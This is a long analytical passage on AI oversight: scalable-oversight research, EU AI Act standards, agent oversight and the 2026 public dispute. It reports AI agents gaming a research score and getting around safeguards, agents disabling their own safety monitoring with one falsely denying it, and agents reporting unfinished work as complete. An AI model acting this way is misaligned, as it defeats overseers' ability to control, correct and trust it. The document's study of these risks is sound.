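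Model judges behaved differently from human judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than the human participants. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that a model judge is a fair substitute for a person.

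### What the tests measure

In nearly all of these experiments, success means that a weaker judge reaches the right answer or that a model trained on weak supervision performs better. Measuring either requires an answer key, which researchers have for exams, mathematics and code. No answer key exists for whether three weeks in hospital excuses sending a payslip late, because someone with the authority to do so has to decide that.

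The tests cover little of what lawyers and ethicists mean by oversight. The overseer is a paid participant or a small model that can only give a verdict. The experiments don't test whether the overseer could stop the system or would have to answer to the person affected. A safety researcher could correctly reply that the power to stop a system and accountability are of little use when the overseer cannot tell good output from bad, and Article 14 doesn't convincingly address this problem. But the research has come close to treating accurate judgement as all of oversight, when it is only one part.

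There are also two justifications for using models as overseers, and they are easy to confuse. Burns and colleagues used a small model to stand in for a person. Kenton and colleagues gave a different reason in 2026, that AI companies may use each generation of models to judge the next. If so, the model is the actual overseer, and its differences from people matter less to the experiment, though they matter more to anyone who expected "oversight" to involve a person.

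Research on scalable oversight still involves people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwiching idea to non-experts who want a model to build software for them but cannot check the code. Researchers in the related area of AI control assume that the model may be untrustworthy and look for ways to use it safely anyway.

AI has also done some of the research on oversight. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had set nine Claude agents to work on the weak-to-strong problem. Two researchers had spent seven days on earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a larger model with Anthropic's production training systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

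The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to submit both possible labels for a test example and see which raised the score. When the researchers added safeguards, the agents found ways around them. Somebody had to notice the cheating, a task much closer to that of Sheridan's supervisor, who watches a process, than to that of a judge who scores answers.

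### Use at the leading laboratories

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production. This still seems right for debate and amplification. Google's debate training was an experiment on mathematics, and Anthropic's production trial of a weak-to-strong method did not produce a clear gain. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey from September, also said it was too early to rank debate and its rivals for AI agents in real use. Companies don't publish everything about how they train models, though, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody uses these methods.

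The claim is harder to defend if scalable oversight includes any use of AI to help people check AI. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a model that reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. Developers there reacted positively to more than 80% of its comments. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same model, so they might share blind spots. Trębacz calls this scalable oversight in practice and warns that developers may rely on it too much.

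Her definition is that people's ability to verify code should grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. That is closer to the 2016 problem than to the 2022 one. OpenAI's developers could presumably understand most individual changes, but there are too many to read. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar point about AI research in general. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before experts can no longer understand it. Most experiments since 2022 were designed for the 2022 problem.

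In April 2026 OpenAI released a feature for its coding agent in which a second agent, rather than the user, approves or refuses actions that would take the first beyond its permitted area. Users previously had to approve many of the agent's actions themselves or give it full access. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the feature in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Here "human oversight" keeps its older sense of a person deciding at the time, and the title presents doing without it as the purpose of the feature.

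## Standards, guidance and delay in the EU, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, deciding what counts as "effective" oversight under Article 14 has fallen mostly to standards committees and officials writing non-binding guidance. Lawmakers have meanwhile postponed the compliance date.

### How a committee can settle what a law means

In EU product law, the legislature usually sets essential requirements in broad terms, and private standards bodies then write detailed specifications for meeting them. These harmonised standards are voluntary. But once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a "presumption of conformity" with the law, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a standard on quality management. An authority can still find that such a product breaks the law, but it must first overcome the presumption.

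This matters for the benefits office because the providers of most high-risk systems, including those used for public benefits, assess their own compliance. A provider that followed the standard on oversight could cite it, while one that ignored it would have to argue from the text of Article 14 alone that people can oversee its system effectively. The standards committee's list of acceptable measures may therefore matter more in practice than the wording of Article 14.

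The Commission asked for AI standards in 2021 and gave the work to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu describes six steps: the Commission's request, drafting, a public enquiry, a formal vote, publication and a final assessment. Companies and other interested parties take part through their national bodies, and some European organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), also follow the work. A working group on "foundational and societal aspects" is drafting the standard on human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists three of the experts involved: Patrick Bezombes and Enrico Panai, both convenors, and Eva Marečková.

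The affiliations of such experts have become a subject of dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness. According to its summary, a complainant had argued that EU case law treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the public should know the affiliations of the people drafting them. The complainant also called AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced". The argument is stronger for standards on oversight than for, say, the format of a log file. Engineers have no special authority to decide whether a person may review a refusal only after the claimant has missed the rent, because that is partly a question about rights.

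The committees are also in a hurry. The Commission blamed the delays on a shortage of technical expertise and said it would check each draft before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, failed its vote and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted a version of it on 12 July 2026, less than six months after the enquiry closed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). For six of the most delayed drafts, they decided to publish straight after a successful enquiry without the usual formal vote, which saves time but removes a stage at which somebody could object.

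### The draft on human oversight

Until early 2026, a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight. VDE, a German engineering association, still described it that way in February. In March the standards bodies approved a separate Part 3 on "transparency and human oversight", according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. When Part 1 went to enquiry on 28 May, its title in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* was just "Logging". Part 3 came out in Germany on 7 August and now covers only human oversight.

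*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the working drafts were confidential until they reached the enquiry stage. People outside the committees could comment on the finished scheme but had little chance to influence how the drafters divided up the subject. According to DIN, the German standards body, the German enquiry on Part 3 ran for two months, until 7 October. DIN sells the draft from €105.20.

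The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows the division. The draft has three categories of oversight measure:

- **retrospective review**, in which someone checks results afterwards;
- **alert-triggered intervention**, in which a warning brings a person in;
- **continuous monitoring** of the system as it runs.

These categories differ from the expert group's human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Routine sign-off, which the benefits office has, isn't a separate category, though the drafters may count it as a kind of review. The decision whether to use a system at all isn't a category either. Only biometric identification has its own clauses on preventing the use of unreviewed results.

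The draft goes beyond Article 14 in several places. It has clauses on the time available to react, on "overload and conflict", and on what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, the situation that worried Wiener in 1960. It also covers testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. If providers had to test their systems with people before selling them, the EU would have part of what Green asked for in 2022.

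But the two clauses on automation bias together take up less than a page (p. 21), while biometric identification gets about three. Much will depend on whether a provider can pass the test by showing that a warning appears on the screen, or has to show that reviewers catch planted errors. The first approach amounts to a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that checklists are easy to apply but may do little to reduce risk, and that nobody could write a complete one, since it might have to cover anything from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

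Staffing is the weak point here as well. The British edition, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the document as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft has rules on measures that a provider leaves to the deployer, and on how much risk may remain when it does so. A provider could perhaps specify that nobody should review more than 40 claims a day, but whether the benefits office then hires enough caseworkers depends on Article 26 and the office's budget.

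The draft also devotes about two pages to terms related to human oversight, an expression that is not in the AI Act's list of definitions. In a separate proposal published by BSI, the standards writers plan an introductory report that can include "key stabilised terms and definitions" from drafts on which they have reached consensus. The report would not introduce new terms or interpret terms that EU law defines. EU law does not define "human oversight", so the report could take the meaning of that term from the standard.

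### Control, according to ISO and IEC

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define control as purposeful action on a process to meet specified objectives. They define a system as controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. Under these definitions, a thermostat controls a heater, and one AI system could control another.

Another document, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on "human control and monitoring of AI systems". In its scope, ISO/IEC call the two together human oversight, so control is part of oversight. The German enquiry on the draft ended in February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025). The guidance would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but committees often borrow from one another, and a company selling worldwide would probably prefer a single set of terms.

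Controllability is also a weaker requirement than what safety researchers call corrigibility, because a controllable system might still resist intervention or mislead the person who might intervene. The difference hardly matters for a system that sorts benefit claims by a fixed formula, but it could matter a lot for a language model that writes the explanations a caseworker reads.

### What the guides tell providers to do

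Providers that cannot wait for the standards can turn to guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a guide to Article 14 with two running examples, one of them a system for granting aid. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, covered similar topics in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Neither document is binding, and the TechDispatch explicitly offers no legal interpretation. The table compares both documents with the headings of the draft standard.

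| | AESIA | EDPS | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | People at the provider and the deployer | At least one human operator | "Designated persons" |
| What do they oversee? | Single decisions, the system over its life cycle, or its use as a whole | The system's operation and its decisions | Outputs and operation, in light of identified risks |
| When? | At various stages, with a person present at some point | Mainly in real time, before a result takes effect | Afterwards, on an alert, or continuously |
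| With what power? | Intervene, ignore a decision, or decide not to use the system | Intervene, with real authority to disagree | Disregard, override, reverse, or move the system to a safe state |
| To what end? | Protect human autonomy, manage risk and keep people responsible | Better decisions and less harm | Manage risk |

The introduction to AESIA's guide follows the expert group's 2019 guidelines almost sentence by sentence. It includes the group's view that oversight helps ensure a system does not undermine human autonomy, a purpose that lawmakers had moved from Article 14 to the recitals. AESIA also keeps the group's three approaches, but the English version of its guide calls them human participation, human control and human command, with "human control" replacing the group's "human-on-the-loop". AESIA therefore uses "control" for one of three forms of oversight, while ISO treats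 control as part of all oversight.

EDPS and the draft standard disagree most sharply about timing. EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because that is the last chance to stop a harmful result before it reaches anyone. The draft standard treats retrospective review as a separate category. If the benefits system paid or refused claims automatically and a manager checked refusals at the end of each month, the check would fit the draft's headings as an oversight measure, though the provider would still have to show that it suits the risk. For EDPS, the check would come too late to stop a wrongful refusal from reaching the claimant. Someone refused on the 2nd would wait four weeks before anyone opened the hospital letter.

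AESIA and the EDPS also differ on what makes oversight good enough. AESIA lists "human presence at some point in the process" as a condition, together with a system whose reasoning and results people can interpret. The EDPS defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves the decisions. By that definition, caseworkers who raise the number of errors from 100 to 130 are not providing meaningful oversight, however conscientious they are. This demanding standard leaves little room for the older idea that a human hearing is worth having even when it doesn't make the result more accurate.

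Much of the EDPS document lists assumptions that the EDPS considers false. One is that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. A welfare system should do this when, for example, income records conflict with what a claimant declared, but somebody has to build that in. Another is that a decision is not automated if a human makes it in the end. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to treat the system as if it ran by itself and add effective oversight. The caseworkers in the benefits office were supposed to provide that oversight, so the office would need to redesign their job or have somebody oversee them too.

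AESIA also recognises that reviewers can be unreliable. Its list of measures includes an entry headed "Awareness. Forced error", which appears similar to Neely's proposal to plant known mistakes in reviewers' work. The two documents differ more in their starting points, because AESIA works through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and suggests ways to comply, while EDPS asks whether the usual ways of complying work.

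The Commission has given no comparable guidance. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft was more than three months late and that guidance on the obligations themselves is to follow. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. A caseworker who really decides can therefore take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but cannot take the system outside the AI Act.

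### Does delay keep the question open?

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as public benefits and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. It did not change the wording of Article 14.

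The sixteen extra months could be a chance to learn, since most of the physician experiments on automation bias are recent and the committee could use their results. Standards are also easier to revise than laws. The drafters moved oversight out of Part 1 and then separated it from transparency within a few months, which the legislature could hardly have done so quickly.

But the delay more likely strengthens the standards writers' position. If the duties had applied in August 2026, with no standard in place, providers would have had to work out for themselves what effective oversight requires, and authorities and eventually courts would have judged their answers. Some of those answers might have been better than the committee's. With the later date, the standard has a good chance of being ready before the duties apply, and providers will have a strong reason to adopt its categories before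 any court has considered the matter. AESIA already plans to revise its guide as the standards develop. While the Act was open for amendment in 2026, lawmakers did not define "effectively" or ask for evidence that overseers can do the job.

The public is getting a simpler version of the oversight requirement. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) reported in late August that AI would not be allowed to make a final hiring decision without a qualified human. Article 14 requires only that a human be able to step in. The news story also gave the old starting date, which lawmakers had changed a month earlier.

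### Loss of control and the Code of Practice

The safety researchers' concerns entered EU regulation separately, through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code gave companies procedures for dealing with the loss of human control, which the AI Act had only mentioned in Recital 110. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025), independent experts developed the code with many stakeholders, and it was published on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, more than two years before Article 14 will.

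The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. It requires signatories always to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives them or resists changes to its goals. This is roughly the absence of corrigibility, a term Soares and colleagues had defined at a workshop a decade earlier.

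Signatories have to evaluate their models for these risks, reduce them, and proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise they may have to restrict a model, withdraw it or not release it. Under Article 14, the caseworker can reject a result or stop the system but cannot keep it off the market. The signatories' power resembles the expert group's human-in-command, except that the people in command work for the company that built the model and profits from it.

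The word "oversight" has a third meaning in the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code's eighth commitment requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Risk oversight here is part of corporate governance. The overseer supervises the company's procedures for managing risk and may never look at a model's outputs.

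Under the Code, the people with these responsibilities must have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. The Act requires only "necessary support" for people who oversee high-risk systems. A risk committee at an AI company that has signed the Code therefore has a clearer claim to time and staff than a caseworker who oversees a high-risk system.

Article 14 is meant to guard against overseers who trust the system too much, while the Code requires companies to consider that the model itself might work against the people supervising it. Some compliance experts have started to connect the two concerns. Nannini and colleagues, including Panai, one of the convenors of the oversight draft, say that one problem providers face under the Act is the risk that reinforcement learning teaches an AI agent to evade oversight. But in early 2026 they found no guidance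 specifically on agents from the Commission's AI Office.

### A British committee on mere presence

The UK is outside this system, and its Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was more direct. In a report of 14 September 2026, the committee wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement in an automated decision. According to Crick's summary of the committee's test in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the reviewer should know enough, and be independent enough, to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. The physicians who gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones would probably not meet this test.

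Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, thinks the test needs two additions. Reviewers must have permission and enough time to act on their conclusions, and the person affected should know that AI was involved, get reasons and have an effective way to bring a challenge. Crick would put the affected person's rights "inside the same system boundary" as monitoring and intervention. EU law puts them in separate articles, and the draft standard's contents list has no heading for them.

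The committee's recommendations are not yet binding. They also cover the most powerful models, for which the committee wants independent evaluation and a ban on developing systems that risk very serious harm, for example because they could evade effective human control. The committee, too, therefore proposes separate remedies for the two problems. It wants better-informed reviewers for automated decisions and a ban where human review could not be expected to work.

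## AI agents and the public argument over human control, 2025 to 2026

In most of the rules and tests described so far, a person judges a single result, such as a refusal, a heart sound or the winner of a debate. AI agents are harder to oversee this way. An agent is a system that works towards a goal in many steps, choosing the steps itself and using software tools to carry them out, usually with little supervision.

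*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an early example from 2025, when Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month. Claude found suppliers for drinks employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked for them, and lost money. A manager who looked at any one discount might have allowed it. The loss came from Claude's behavior over the whole month, so a human could not have prevented it by vetoing a single decision.

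### What changes when a system acts

Suppose the imagined benefits office replaces its screening system with an agent that handles each claim from start to finish. The agent reads the form, looks up income records, writes to employers, asks claimants for missing documents and then pays or refuses the claim. If a claim takes 30 steps, the day's 1,000 claims produce 30,000 steps. If five caseworkers divided these steps equally and had to approve every one, they would have 4.8 seconds for each.

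Caseworkers could approve only the final result, but by then the agent will have taken the earlier steps. If it has written to an employer to check a payslip, the employer now knows that the claimant applied for benefits. A caseworker can reverse a refusal of benefits but not that disclosure. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output, which suits recommendations better than actions.

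Agents also work faster than people can read. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a conscientious user would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and its exchanges with other software. In practice, users mostly see a series of permission requests, and after approving enough of them they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Even people paid to check AI output look for shortcuts. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, cites a news report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading.

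Testing an agent beforehand helps less than testing a scoring system, because nobody can list every sequence of actions the agent might take. The agent's own report of its actions may also be wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues trace "human-in-the-loop" to aviation, where a person has to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person has to authorise an attack; and to machine learning, where a person's responses become training data. These meanings could coexist fairly easily while they applied to different people, but someone using an agent now fills all three roles at once, while also wanting the agent to finish the job.

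The engineers' scale from 1978 has a similar problem, because its title limited it to a single decisive step. No one level on the scale describes the benefits agent, which might look up a record without asking, wait for approval before paying, and report a letter only after sending it.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's AI Act rests on tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each person's role is clear. They think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to run largely without people. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The benefits agent would count as high-risk because of what the office uses it for, but an agent that manages somebody's email probably would not.

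### Two new communities and one phrase

People who use agents have also had to work out what controlling one means. Two agent projects attracted attention in early 2026: OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own computer, and Moltbook, a social network where agents post and vote while humans mostly watch. Each soon had a forum on Reddit, and *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares what people wrote in the two.

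They collected 865 posts and 1,868 comments, about half of the total from each forum, and combined them into 698 discussion threads. They then used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, which produced three topics for the combined threads. One analyst read the main words and some typical threads for each topic and assigned the topic to one of six themes, such as "human control/oversight" or "security/privacy". The table shows the share of each forum's threads that fell under each of the three resulting themes.

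| Theme | OpenClaw forum | Moltbook forum |
|---|---|---|
| Human control/oversight | 54.6% | 20.1% |
| Task delegation/usage | 34.6% | 0.9% |
| Reliability/execution risk | 10.9% | 79.0% |

Shi and DiFranzo found a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.418 between the two forums' themes, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Grouping the threads by a different method gave a divergence of about 0.40. Cosine similarity, which would be 1 if the forums had the same mix of themes, was 0.372. In a permutation test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.0005. Cramér's V, which measures how strongly forum and theme are associated on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.706.

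They also used a separate topic model for each forum to see which themes readers rewarded, multiplying the number of posts on each theme by the posts' average vote score. Human control ranked first on the OpenClaw forum with 1,004 points, followed by the cost of running models with 516. On the Moltbook forum, it ranked second with 1,925 points, behind security and privacy with 2,335.

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that "human control" was a central concern in both communities but meant different things to them. On the OpenClaw forum it meant permissions and limits, which covered who may run what and how to undo a mistake. On the Moltbook forum it meant legitimacy and trust, including whether a post really came from an agent and who answers for what an agent writes. If so, the groups would want different remedies. A permission system could stop an OpenClaw agent from deleting files, but Moltbook's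 readers would still need something like a label on each post to know who was speaking.

This reading is plausible, but the figures support only part of it. They show that the forums discussed different things, which is not very surprising, since one is about installing software and the other about watching agents talk. The names "openclaw" and "moltbook" were among the main words in the topics, so the model could separate the forums partly by name. None of the three combined topics had "control", "oversight" or "permission" among its ten main words. "Human control" was the analyst's label for a topic, so the study doesn't establish that people on both forums used the phrase. The combined model put most Moltbook threads under reliability, while the claim about legitimacy and trust depends on the analyst's reading of the discussions.

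Shi and DiFranzo mostly acknowledge the study's other limits. A single analyst labelled the data, so nobody could check whether a second would have agreed. The data come only from Reddit. Collection ran from 1 January to 6 February 2026, but both forums became active only on 30 January, which leaves eight days. Shi and DiFranzo write that expectations about oversight "crystallize early", but eight days of discussion can't show whether those expectations became fixed afterwards.

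### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the usual remedy, keeping a human in the loop, undermines itself because "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's irony to agents, arguing that people who rely on an agent lose the skill and knowledge they need to catch its mistakes. Users also fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

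Mitchell and colleagues add the problem that training can adapt an agent to its user's fatigue, which did not happen with the dials in Bainbridge's control rooms. Companies often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of what they do, and a tired user approves quickly, especially if the agent's summary is fluent and confident. If the company counts those approvals as successes, training will favour summaries that are easy to approve without thinking, and the next version will be harder to oversee.

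Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and want developers and employers to combine several. An agent could stop before a serious action and require the user to verify it, or finish a unit of work and present all the changes at once. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the task without AI. They could also plant known errors to see who catches them, and make sure the person approving an agent's work does not benefit from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring overseers this closely is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance.

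One of their suggestions is to have users record their own view before seeing the agent's. This looks doubtful because it did not protect the physicians in the heart-sound experiment once the AI was failing.

They also respond to the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for a user to judge, they say, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They accept that better explanations would help, but only if users have the attention to read them. To the claim that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, they reply that training those agents depends on ratings from the same tired people.

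The argument seems right about attention, since approval fatigue is easy to observe and resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals and power stations. The evidence for lasting damage is thinner. Much of it concerns people using AI to write or think, or comes from users' own reports, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the brain-activity findings as initial. Their position paper reports no new experiment. To test for lasting damage, researchers would need to follow people who supervise agents over several months and compare them with similar people who don't.

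### Setting the limits beforehand

A different response is to have humans do most of their work before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a philosophical account of this approach, which Baum and Laux had already named in their taxonomy of human involvement.

Their example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, because the slot is taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the declined meetings are requests for supervision. The professor considers mentoring central to the job and would object to the pattern, though not to any one refusal. Having the professor approve every message would defeat the purpose of the agent. A periodic check of overall patterns would be too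 coarse to convey what the professor cares about.

Baum and colleagues want the professor to write what they call a normative agenda. For the benefits office, an agenda might contain the following:

- **purposes:** pay everyone who is entitled, and do it within five days;
- **boundaries:** never write to an employer without the claimant's consent;
- **considerations:** illness can excuse a late document, and the loss of rent money is a serious harm;
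- **escalation triggers:** pass a claim to a caseworker before refusing it for lateness if there is an unread attachment.

The agent then works within the agenda, and software enforces at least some of the boundaries regardless of what the agent tries to do. Afterwards a person reviews what happened, looks for patterns as well as single errors, and revises the agenda. For example, the reviewer might find that refusals for lateness fall mostly on people in hospital, a pattern no one in the original office could see, and address it in the next version.

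This is close to Sheridan's supervisor, who plans, instructs the computer and learns from the result. Baum and colleagues add an account of responsibility in which, if the agent harms someone in a way the professor's role required guarding against, the professor owes that person an answer, even if the agenda was reasonable and the harm unforeseeable. The professor may offer a justification or an excuse, and blame is appropriate only if neither is available. If the software failed to follow a good agenda, its provider owes an answer too. A neglected student could therefore demand an explanation without first proving that someone was at fault. That gives affected people more than Article 14 does, though Baum and colleagues acknowledge that those people would also need recognised standing and the resources to use it.

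The proposal has a serious limit for public services because it covers only one person supervising one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say it would need further work before it applied to an institution. In the benefits office, the minister, the manager and the caseworkers might each want a different agenda. Writing an agenda takes time and attention, which the caseworkers never had. An office can also draft an agenda and hold inspections purely for show, which Baum and colleagues call oversight theatre.

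### Is it still oversight under Article 14?

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. They match their requirements to four of the five abilities that the article lists, leaving out awareness of automation bias. That bias could easily return during inspection, when a person reads records that the agent helped to produce. Baum and colleagues themselves cite tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete.

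In the EU, the Commission's 2020 White Paper counted limits built in at the design stage as a form of oversight, and a recital to the AI Act mentions constraints that the system cannot override. But Article 14 of the Act also requires that overseers be able to reject an output "in any particular situation" and intervene while the system runs, and someone who has only written an agenda cannot do either.

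Anticipatory oversight probably counts as part of compliance but not all of it. Baum and colleagues seem to agree, because they present it as a complement to intervention. In their scheme, the agenda's triggers determine when a person gets involved, so the legal power to override is only as useful as those triggers. If the benefits agent never flags a letter from a hospital, the caseworker is never prompted to use the right to override the refusal.

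It is also unclear who has the duty, because Article 14 binds the provider, while the deployer would normally supply the agenda. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider in law, and Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could have that effect. They are firmer on the ethics. They think present agents probably do not meet their conditions in any demanding sense, and that high-risk uses should wait until agents do. In their view, going ahead anyway may or may not break Article 14, depending on the case.

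### Oversight as a trait of the model

AI companies have also tried to make respect for oversight part of the model's character. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). This is much the same aim as corrigibility, but Anthropic pursues it through training instead of a mathematical guarantee.

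A model leaving human controls alone is more a condition for oversight than a form of it, because users could still approve everything without reading it. Anthropic's guidance on agents does give the user a role. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as emphasising what the user specifies at the start and the agent's own decision to come back with questions. After the start, though, the user's involvement depends on the agent noticing that it needs help.

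In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two recent incidents in which its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed too hard to finish the task, but that it had no satisfying explanation. It did not rank the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

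OpenAI found both incidents, but two cases can't show how often this happens. They do show why the instruction "do not undermine oversight" is hard to follow. Developers routinely make legitimate changes to monitoring software, so an agent has to judge which changes its overseers would accept. The agents in these cases apparently judged wrongly, and the false denial would have made the mistake harder to correct.

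### The dispute of November 2026

By then a broader argument had begun about whether people should stay in charge at all. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would take over as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this because they think the outcome "inevitable", not because they think it good. On 11 November Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described someone at a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. This person did not prefer that outcome but saw no alternative, and thought it much better than everyone dying.

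Two weeks later the news site Axios published the report by Mills. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, it described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It presented this alongside past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

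Executives at rival companies had been taking the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

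Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task from beginning to end. He thought giving AI more autonomy in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug was often desirable and would save lives. He also thought it might be right to slow or stop some uses, for example to limit job losses or to keep AI from building its successors without enough human supervision.

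Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit the distinction between tasks and government reasonably well. A passage in a 2024 essay fits less well because it imagines AI systems distributing economic resources. However, Amodei raised this as one possible future and suggested that the distribution could derive from human values.

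Amodei also complained that rivals "repeat slogans like 'human control and agency'" without "doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

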